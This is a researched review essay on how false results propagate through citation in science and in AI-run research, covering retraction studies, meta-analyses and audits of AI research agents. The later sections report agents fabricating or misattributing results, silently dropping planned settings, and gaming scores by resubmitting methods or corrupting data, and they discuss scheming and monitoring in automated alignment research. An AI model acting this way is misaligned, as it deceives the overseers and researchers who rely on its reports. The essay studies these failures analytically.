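Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact*, used control groups. They found that retracted papers and their authors lost citations, but the loss did not seem to spread through the wider network. The control groups make this better evidence on whether other scientists lose citations for citing a retracted paper, though it doesn't show whose conclusions were wrong.

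### How citation made a weak claim look like a fact

To learn whether a claim has spread, someone has to read what the citing papers say about it. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital, did this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that amyloid-beta, the protein found in Alzheimer's plaques, also builds up in patients' muscle fibers and injures them. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), he collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used to support or dispute it.

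Four influential experimental papers, all from one laboratory, supported the claim. Six others weakened or contradicted it, including two from that same laboratory. Three of the six came from independent groups, who studied 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibers. Yet 94 percent of the citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones.

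Reviews then multiplied the effect. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If 20 papers cite a review that cites four experiments, that creates 80 paths without any new data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, while the number of critical paths reached 28. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all paths.

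Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One group had found neither amyloid-beta nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation. Another paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but later authors cited it as stating that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations given in support of this idea about timing, nine were to papers that didn't mention it.

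The same problems appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 that the NIH had funded, and the agency released nine. Eight of these cited the evidence selectively or presented guesses as facts. One justified its focus on amyloid-beta by stating that the protein's precursor accumulates early, though neither paper it cited had stated this as fact.

Greenberg tested how much the selective citation mattered by simulating a network in which authors who cited supportive evidence also cited the critical evidence then available. He ranked the papers with a method like the one search engines use for web pages. In the simulated network, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

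He studied why people believed the claim and did not test experimentally whether it was true. Classifying the papers also required judgment, and a colleague checked only 17 percent of them. But the imbalance is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain.

Greenberg's result seems to conflict with van der Vet and Nijveen's, but the two studies covered very different lengths of time. Van der Vet and Nijveen followed a prominent result for about two years and found that researchers who used it still cited the source. Greenberg followed a claim for 15 years, long enough for authors to start citing reviews instead of experiments.

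### Finding the citations that carry an argument

Greenberg's citation network shows which papers repeated a claim, but not which of their conclusions depend on it. The keystone method is meant to identify those conclusions by applying the test of reliance to individual citations and marking the ones an argument needs.

Fu and Schneider then check whether the citing sentence relies on the cited paper's own main finding or on something that paper only passes along from another source. In the second case, a retraction could leave the evidence intact, because the evidence comes from the other source. This was true of the three papers that cited only the curve-fitting step of the chemistry protocol with the file-sorting error. The support for that step came from an older paper in the protocol's reference list.

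The method is hard to use on a large scale. Fu and Schneider estimated in 2020 that more than 800,000 articles directly cite a retracted paper. Trained curators take 10 to 20 minutes to map a paper's claims and evidence under a similar scheme. At that rate, one person working full-time would need roughly 70 to 130 years to map 800,000 articles. In *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers*, Fu, Schneider and Blake (2021) proposed speeding up the work with software that classifies sentences by their role in an argument to pick out the likely keystones.

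### Retracted trials in medical evidence

Reliance is much easier to measure in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials into one estimate. Researchers can remove one trial, repeat the calculation and see how much the estimate changes.

In a project called VITALITY, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied how retracted trials had affected meta-analyses, and reported the results in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They identified 1,330 retracted randomized trials, searched the 82,398 citations to them, and found 847 systematic reviews that had included the trials' data in their calculations. They could reproduce 3,902 of the original meta-analyses, allowing only tiny rounding differences, and reran each one without the retracted trials.

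| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

This is the clearest available measure of reliance because it depends on arithmetic rather than a reader's opinion of a citation. It covers only meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, so it doesn't mean that 8 percent of all medical evidence points the wrong way.

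Small meta-analyses were more vulnerable. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more. An invented example shows why. Suppose that three sound trials of a drug find an average effect of −0.02, which is practically nothing, and a fabricated trial of the same size finds 0.9. If each trial has a standard error of 0.2, the combined effect and its standard error are

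(3 × −0.02 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.21 and 0.2 / √4 = 0.10

The effect is just over twice its standard error, so it is statistically significant and the drug seems to work. With 19 sound trials instead of three, the combined effect would be only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.04, which would not support recommending the drug.

Removing the fabricated trial changes the direction of the effect in both cases, but the change matters only in the first. Some of the 8.4 percent may therefore be trivial changes, from just above zero to just below it. The 16 percent also needs careful interpretation, because removing even a sound trial makes an estimate less precise and can make it statistically insignificant.

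Xu and colleagues used a stricter standard when they looked for effects on medical practice. They counted a review as distorted only if removing the retracted trials changed both the direction and the significance of an effect, or reversed an effect that stayed significant. Evidence from 68 such reviews had gone into 157 guideline documents. All 157 need checking, but they are not necessarily wrong, because some may have had other good evidence for the same advice.

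Many of the reviewers could not have known that trials they included would be retracted. Half of the retracted trials were retracted more than 21 months after publication, which was long enough for other researchers to include them in a review.

### What changes after a retraction

Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years after it, a relative fall of nearly two-thirds.

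Some cases are much worse than that average. *Self-correction in science* describes a paper that was cited 232 times before its retraction in 2007 and 1,192 times afterward. An online tool classified most of the citations as simple mentions, 28 as supporting the paper, and only eight as contrasting with it.

Authors who cite a retracted paper seldom warn their readers. Hsiao and Schneider examined the text around such citations for *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021). Only 5.4 percent of the passages written after a retraction mentioned the retraction, according to Mohasel Arjomandi. Much of this is probably because authors don't know the paper was retracted. When van der Vet and Nijveen searched Google Scholar for the sirtuin paper a year after its retraction, the paper came up first with no warning, and the retraction notice was on the second page.

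Telling authors about a retraction often doesn't lead to a correction. In one trial, researchers identified 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted work and wrote to their authors. Huang and colleagues report that 44 replied and only 11 took any corrective action. Some of the others may have had nothing to correct, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a review of research-integrity tools, also reports that only 5 percent of systematic reviews are corrected after a retraction.

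Retraction also affects related, unretracted research. According to Mohasel Arjomandi's summary, Azoulay and colleagues reported in 2015 that related articles lose 5 to 10 percent of their citations and that the field gets fewer new articles and less funding. This fits poorly with Shuai's finding that the penalty stays local, but the two teams may have defined related work differently. This loss of citations could be useful if scientists are avoiding papers that relied on the false result. It could also be unfair to sound work on the same subject, and citation totals don't show how much of each is happening.

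After a retraction, the authors' earlier papers are also cited less. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that these papers lost an average of 6.9 percent of their citations a year compared with similar papers. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. Scientists who report their own errors may differ from those who don't, but the result suggests that admitting a mistake harms a reputation less than many scientists probably fear.

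### Does one retraction lead to others?

One retraction rarely seems to lead to others, though it should if many papers depended on the retracted work and journals checked them. Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, studied papers retracted for plagiarism or fake peer review. Only 1.6 percent of citations to the plagiarism group, and 2.4 percent of citations to the fake-review group, came from papers that were themselves retracted. A plagiarized result may still be true, so these categories are a poor test of what happens when a finding is false.

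The newest evidence comes from Mohasel Arjomandi's study of a broader set of 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. He recorded which papers cited work that had been retracted by January 2024, then checked which were themselves retracted between February 2024 and October 2026. Journals retracted 0.27 percent of the papers with one retracted reference and 0.035 percent of those with none.

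Part of this gap arose because retractions come in waves at particular journals. But among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had roughly three times the odds of later being retracted. This doesn't show that false results spread from one paper to the next. The strongest warning sign was citing a product of a paper mill, a business that sells fake research papers. Papers from the same mill may cite one another, so their common origin could explain why they are all unreliable.

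The number of retracted references in a paper is a weak signal that the paper itself is bad. Journals later retracted nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, and 84 percent of all later retractions involved papers that cited no retracted work. Reviews dominated the top of the ranking because they have long reference lists, and journals almost never retract them. This is a reason to exclude reviews from the screen, as Mohasel Arjomandi recommends, but the VITALITY results show that some need correcting.

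### What the $58 million estimate leaves out

In 2014 Stern and colleagues estimated that papers retracted for misconduct accounted for about $58 million in direct NIH funding between 1992 and 2012. The NIH spends billions of dollars every year, so this is a tiny share of its spending, and false results might seem to cost little.

The estimate covers only the money that paid for the retracted papers. It leaves out honest errors, false papers that journals never retracted, other funders, the cost of investigations, failed replications, and all the dependent work. If a retracted study cost $400,000 and five other groups each spent as much on experiments that assumed its result, the estimate would include only $400,000 of the $2.4 million spent. Some of the other $2 million might still have bought useful measurements, so counting all of it as waste would be wrong too.

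Estimates for single cases, by contrast, have often been too high because they included whole fields, as with the $588 million for research on adult stem cells and the heart. A realistic total lies between the cost of the false papers and the cost of all related research. To find it, someone would have to read the dependent studies and decide how much of each would hold up without the false result, and nobody has done that for any large group of retractions.

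## How reliable are AI research systems when they build on earlier results?

Current AI research systems misreport their own work too often for anyone to build on their papers without checking the code and data behind them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a benchmark in which AI agents wrote 135 follow-ups to recent scientific papers. Only 21 passed an integrity audit, though the best agent passed 11 times out of 15. Audits like this examine each project separately, and no published study seems to have followed an error through a series of AI-written papers.

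In AI-run research, AI systems choose or carry out most steps, from picking the question to writing up the result, with little human checking. These systems use large language models, which are programs trained to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. An agent is a language model that can also take actions such as searching for papers or running code.

### Where a system takes an earlier result as given

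Agent Laboratory, a system released in 2025, follows the usual stages. A "PhD" agent finds and summarizes papers, then plans an experiment with a "postdoc" agent. "Engineer" agents prepare the data, and a module called mle-solver writes the experiment's code, runs it, fixes errors and tries to improve its score. Finally, a "professor" agent and the PhD agent write a report, which another module revises to raise its score from an automated reviewer.

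Each stage of an AI research system normally accepts the output of the one before it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that early errors can grow in later stages. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the finished paper may still look consistent because the same error appears in every section.

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) reports that some of Agent Laboratory's plans relied on changing a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, but the chosen models didn't allow this. When the code failed, the system deleted the setting to clear the error, so the experiment no longer tested the planned method. The system couldn't go back and revise the plan, and it wrote the paper as if the setting had worked.

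An error in an AI research system's stored notes can spread to several papers. AutoResearchClaw, for example, comes with a hand-compiled list of important papers. One entry lists a real 2013 paper under the invented title "SGD with Momentum." The system automatically adds this entry to papers on related subjects, and Meng and colleagues found it in all three papers the system wrote about one task. A wrong title does little harm, but a wrong measurement stored in the same way would also appear in every paper, and a reader might mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

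### AgentRxiv

Agents can also build on papers by other agents. Schmidgall and Moor created AgentRxiv, a shared server where copies of Agent Laboratory post their reports and search for earlier ones. The search ranks papers by how closely their text resembles the query, so false results can rank as high as true ones.

In the main experiment, one laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row. Before each paper, its agents reviewed five earlier agent papers and five from an ordinary preprint server. The agents were looking for prompting techniques that would help GPT-4o mini, a small language model, solve more of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test. The model solved 70.2 percent of the problems without help and 78.2 percent with the agents' best technique, which has the model reason along several paths and combines the answers according to its confidence in them.

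When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the procedure without giving the agents access to earlier agent papers, the best score leveled off at about 73.8 percent. Three laboratories that shared their papers reached 79.8 percent. They passed 76 percent after seven papers, while a single laboratory with access to earlier papers needed 23.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of at least 40 attempts on the same 500 problems, and the best of many attempts is usually partly due to luck. But the laboratory without access to earlier papers also reported its best score, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Three more runs, each by a single laboratory with access to earlier papers, averaged 77.4 percent.

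The technique's results on other tests are better evidence that it works. It raised GPT-4o mini's score on medical licensing questions from 74.9 to 81.6 percent. But the average gain across five models and four tests was only 3.3 percent of the original score, and scores on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

Schmidgall and Moor describe invented results as perhaps the most common problem they encountered. The code-repair step sometimes deleted the central part of a method and left a placeholder. In other cases, the code printed realistic accuracies generated from random numbers. When an experiment crashed, the system usually reported the failure accurately, but some papers contained plausible figures that didn't match the experiment. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the automated reviewer encouraged this by favoring papers with better results.

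The researchers checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. This protected the published numbers, but other laboratories could read a paper as soon as an agent uploaded it, so an agent could have built on an invented result before a person checked it.

MATH-500 is a good setting for catching errors in earlier results because each new technique gets a score. But an agent that modifies an earlier technique may measure only its own version. Suppose a paper reports 80 percent for a technique that really scores 72, and a second agent modifies the technique and scores 74. The change helped, but it would look like a failure compared with the reported 80 percent, and the false score would go uncorrected.

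### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues at Google audited 15 papers from each of five systems, including their own, ScientistOne. Each system made three attempts at each of five practical computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud providers. All the systems used the same language model, so differences in their results came mainly from how their developers had organized the work.

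The auditors reran each program and compared its score with the one in the paper. They also looked for programs that broke the task's rules, searched databases for every reference, and compared each paper's description of its method with the code. Language models made some of these judgments. People verified every problem flagged in the scores, rule checks, and references, and a sample of the judgments about methods.

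| System | Reported score reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that don't exist | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

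Some of these failures are less serious than they look. AutoResearchClaw's seven score mismatches came from missing helper files, a different version of the scoring program and random variation, not invented numbers. AI Scientist-v2 was designed for machine-learning experiments, and Meng's group advises against comparing it with the other systems on rule-breaking or how well the method matched the code.

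Other failures happened when information passed from one stage to the next. In four papers, AI Scientist-v2's writing stage received scores from every stage of the experiment and reported one that didn't belong to the final program. One program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, from a side experiment. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent never had access to the program's logic, so it made up names and descriptions for the algorithms. In one DeepScientist paper, the writing agent treated a cost as a score to maximize, which made the worst result look like the best.

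ScientistOne did best on the checks because it attaches a source to each factual claim and compares the claim with the source before finishing the paper. But one of its papers described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the program was a fixed routing method that never used a language model. The same team designed the system and the audit around one standard, so an outside audit would be more convincing. The team's table shows three systems doing worse than human experts on the cloud problem, although the team states that all the systems matched or beat the experts on all five tasks.

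### What reviewers missed without the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three commercial agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 papers in total. An automated reviewer first scored the manuscripts alone, giving Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The scores fell when the three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs.

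| Agent | Score from manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match the code or results | Papers with false or faulty references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The fall doesn't show exactly how much the code mattered, because the second round also used different reviewers and instructions. The last two columns are stronger evidence. For each paper, two of the researchers checked whether the reported numbers appeared in the recorded results and whether the references were real. They judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

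The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at judging papers written by humans. Human reviewers had scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, but the automated reviewer separated them by only 0.25 points. A research system that relied on such a reviewer to choose which papers to build on would get little help.

Codex had the fewest integrity problems, but Zhang and colleagues judged 41 percent of its papers underpowered, meaning the experiments were too small or narrow to support much of a conclusion. An honest report of a weak experiment can still lead to errors in later work if the next system treats the conclusion as settled. All three agents used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact rates may be out of date.

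### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An October 2026 study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested newer models on a benchmark called Into the Unknown. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences, and GPT-6 Astra judged whether each follow-up reported its own work faithfully. Astra was also one of the nine agents and passed most often, with 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed with six, Claude Opus 5.5 with four, and the other six agents with none.

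A model might favor papers that resemble its own writing, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 also judge 30 of the papers. It ranked the agents' developers in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring. But it passed twice as many papers as Astra, so the figure of 21 out of 135 depends partly on the judge.

To find out why papers failed, Alfaqeeh's group examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, so the agents had usually attached real numbers to the wrong results rather than inventing them.

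The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number, but this accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. One paper reported an accuracy of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the agent's files, but the closest match was a setting rather than a result.

The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching entry in the files. To allow for coincidence, it repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If m of the altered numbers match at least as well as the real one, the program calculates

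p = (1 + m) / 11

and accepts the number only if p is at most 0.1, which requires m to be zero, and if the match passes a minimum score. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it accepted. But it accepted only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of those it left unconfirmed were also properly supported. Its approval is therefore useful evidence, but its silence is not evidence of an error.

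A misattributed number may be harder for the next researcher to notice than an invented one, because a real experiment produced it and its size is plausible. The integrity audit covers only the agent's own work, so an agent could report its follow-up accurately and pass even if the paper it was extending was wrong.

### How agents respond to failure and criticism

Agents also tend to keep a weak research design when they should question it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

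The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the researchers' own. But the agents rejected those ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. The graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and their own review process never recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although they finished with more than half of the language-model budget unspent.

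Adding caveats made the papers more honest, but the experiments were still flawed. Later agents that accepted the negative results without retesting them might also avoid ideas that deserved a better test.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same problems.

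These agents faced Duhem's problem, which is that a failed experiment doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* that agents handle this badly because they usually write a single explanation of the failure and act on it. An agent may then keep adjusting the settings of an experiment whose design is flawed, or discard everything and start again.

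When an experimental run fails, SAGE, a system built by Ma's group, proposes three to five explanations for the failure, each with evidence from the run. A separate critic scores how serious each problem is, and a fixed rule determines whether to adjust the method, redesign the experiment or abandon the hypothesis. SAGE produced usable measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, compared with five for a version that wrote a single explanation.

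That is a useful gain, but a usable measurement can still be wrong. SAGE also has to attribute problems to either the method or the design of the experiment, while a separate procedure handles broken code. It has no category for a false result in a paper it relied on, so it might repeatedly redesign a sound experiment because an earlier paper was wrong.

### Results that a machine can check

Some research has a strong automatic check, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical proof as the clearest example. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a convincing but faulty argument fails. A later proof can safely build on a result that has passed this check, but it loses that protection if it assumes a theorem from an unchecked paper. A proof assistant also can't check whether the formal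 statement means what the author intended.

Experiments on AI systems often check results with a test score. In a project that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and their score depended on how well the resulting model performed. Such a score is harder to dispute than a reviewer's opinion, but agents can exploit it. In Meng's audit, one AI-Researcher program raised its score on a database task by shuffling values between columns, which ruined the table.

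Outsiders often can't repeat an AI system's work exactly. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and found public code for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 percent. The survey includes a few systems that predate language models, and the researchers treat the rates as rough. Without the seeds or records, a later researcher who gets a different result may not know whether the original was wrong or the new run went differently.

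### Errors that pass between papers

The best evidence of errors spreading from paper to paper concerns references. *GhostCite* (2026) examined papers from major AI and computer security conferences and found the same faulty references in several of them. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, probably because researchers copied it from one another. The number of invalid references rose as AI writing tools became common, but the analysis doesn't establish that AI was the cause. A copied title also doesn't show whether a false finding spread with it.

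*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a more serious possibility, which it calls "replication laundering." One AI system makes a claim, another cites it as evidence, and the claim then appears to have been confirmed. In the paper's example, a system asked for ways to improve self-control could easily find the many positive studies of ego depletion and miss the large tests that failed to find the effect. Several systems could then recommend the same treatment, but their agreement would mean little because they had all read the same incomplete literature. Replication laundering is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens.

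Retracted sources create a similar risk. Meng's audit counts a reference as false if it matches no database record, so a retracted paper with a correct title would pass. *Dead Science Walking* proposes comparing a system's confidence in a claim with the claim's retraction status and replication record. This would be a more useful test for later research than checking whether the paper exists.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) calls tracing material across generations of AI systems "the central empirical gap." AI-written material has entered the scientific record, and newer systems already reuse published papers. But researchers haven't traced a particular error from one AI-written paper into the conclusion of another.

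Researchers could use AgentRxiv to test how a false result spreads. They could post a paper with a false accuracy figure on a closed server, have several laboratories of AI agents write 40 papers each, and compare those papers with ones from laboratories that never saw the false paper. They could then count how many papers cited the false result, how many reached conclusions that depended on it, and how many agents retested it. At $3.11 a paper, 400 papers from ten laboratories would cost about $1,200, not counting the time people would need to read them.

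## Which lessons from human science carry over to AI-run research?

AI-run research will probably build on false findings faster than human science did, because AI systems produce results faster. They could also expose a false claim faster if there is an easy, decisive test for it. The human cases give more reason to worry about claims without such a test, including many claims about whether an AI system is safe.

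More work will depend on false findings in AI-run research than in the human cases if three premises hold. The first is that AI-run programs will base later work on their own results. The second is that some of those results will be wrong and still pass review. The third is that the checks that ended the human cases will be weaker when copies of one model do most of the research. The evidence for the first two is good, but the third is true only of some checks.

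### An error in 722 manuscripts

Developers already design research agents to build on one another's results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe teams of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that looked for ways to train faults such as deception out of smaller language models. Each agent posted its results and code to a shared forum, where the others could extend them. In one test, on sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief, agents with the forum closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, and agents without it closed 17.1 percent. The researchers ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that sharing helps.

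Audits of AI-written papers have found plenty of errors, and in October 2026 an error in one manuscript turned out to have spread to others. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said he wasn't surprised that an error had spread.

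Three withdrawals in one day are weak evidence of how many of the 722 are wrong. About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unverified proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

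### Which checks survive when copies of one model do the work?

Rival laboratories with their own materials exposed several of the human errors. Rousseau, for example, made his own polywater. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check, because it probably has the same blind spots. In the UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that shared weights and training data may make agents' mistakes more correlated than those of human researchers. They add that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

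Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of an AI model misses 20 percent of errors. If the copies miss errors independently, a team of three will miss only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. But if half of each copy's misses are errors that no copy can detect, the team will miss about 10 percent, and a thousand copies would do hardly any better.

Chen's agents chose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself, an approach that builds on an influential earlier paper. For two other faults, the agents switched when a different approach scored better, so a reliable score can overcome the habit. Using another developer's model may not help much, because when Kirgis and colleagues repeated a project with a rival company's model, it failed in nearly the same ways.

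Outsiders with access to data exposed the flawed Majorana plateau and Schön's duplicated noise. In AI-run research, outsiders depend on what the developer releases. OpenAI published manuscripts and formal proofs, but Sutherland also wanted it to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The company says there are thousands of these.

Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the manuscript on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, and just one had a Lean proof.

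The third check comes from users who need a result to work, as Amgen's scientists did when they tested landmark cancer papers, and it carries over fairly well. In a project at Anthropic, nine copies of Claude outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. But the best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to its production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the second-best method worked on new mathematics problems but worsened performance on new coding problems. Anthropic learned this early because it tried to use the methods, but a claim that nobody tries to use doesn't get this check.

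### Cheap reruns, complete logs and no careers

Experiments can be quicker and cheaper to repeat in AI-run research than they were in the human programs. One group spent about a year trying to reproduce the Aβ\*56 blots, whereas each of Chen's methods takes about 30 minutes to train on one processor. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen's team paid human researchers. However, a rerun mostly tests whether a result was due to chance. If the program or the data contains a mistake, every rerun will repeat it, as happened with OPERA's timing error.

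Computers can also keep much better records than Schön did. Chen's agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results. The system then froze the paper so that an agent couldn't invent a new justification afterward, and a separate model compared the paper with the code. Ding and colleagues found that most systems release less. They also found that no system based on language models had demonstrated the use of an outside check, such as a physical measurement, to validate results within its research loop.

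AI agents have no careers to protect by defending a claim for 16 years, but training may give them a different reason to mislead. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, says that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He adds that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

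Chen's group caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent wrote that the scoring was a lottery, "which makes replication the rational move." Rerunning an experiment is good practice when it's done to check a result, but keeping only the best score is selective reporting. The researchers reported no methods that came from the cheating attempts. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that others might.

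People still have careers and money at stake, too. Information Age suggests that impressive mathematics could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch.

### The arithmetic of delay

The amount of dependent work at the moment of discovery is

D = r × t

where r is the number of new dependent results per week and t is the number of weeks until someone finds the error. A human field that publishes 20 dependent papers a year for two years accumulates 40. Suppose that an AI-run program produces 200 results a week and half of them rely on the false finding. If it takes three weeks to discover the error, the program will have 100 × 3 = 300 dependent results.

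The AI-run program finds its error about 35 times as quickly as the human field, but has 7.5 times as many dependent results to recheck. To have no more than 40, it would have to find the error in less than three days. The formula also assumes that dependent results accumulate at a steady rate. If there were 100 in the first week and the weekly number doubled each week, the total after three weeks would be 700.

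Finding errors may not get much faster if it depends on people reading papers. At one manuscript a day, a mathematician would need about three working years to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports a concern that findings could attract wide attention before anyone verifies them.

Even so, losing 300 AI-written papers may do less harm than losing 40 human-written ones. Agents could repeat 300 of Chen's training runs in about 150 hours of processor time, while a doctoral student can't recover two lost years. The greater danger is that someone will act on the false finding before anyone refutes it, for example by releasing an unsafe model.

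### Why alignment research may resemble the slow cases

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One proposal is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents. In the version Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). If one of these safety assessments is wrong, every later generation depends on it.

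Nobody has a quick, decisive test for scheming. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so they use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. A good score could mean the model is honest or the test is poor, much as a conductance plateau could come from a Majorana state or an ordinary one. Agents may eventually design these tests themselves, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in such a test would affect all the research that uses it to measure progress.

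A large number of studies doesn't remove the problem if they share an assumption. Bowkis's group gives the example of ten papers that all support a model's safety but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scheming seems as likely as not beforehand, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent. But if there is still a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers therefore reveal nothing, the chance of scheming is

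0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051

or about 5 percent, some 50 times as high.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has often corrected its mistakes through repeated testing, especially in physics. They doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

### The case for delegating it anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, and that people may need AI help because human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up with AI development. Much of the work consists of experiments on models, which researchers can run at computer speed with unusually good access to what they are studying. He expects people to judge this work about as well as they judge biology or physics.

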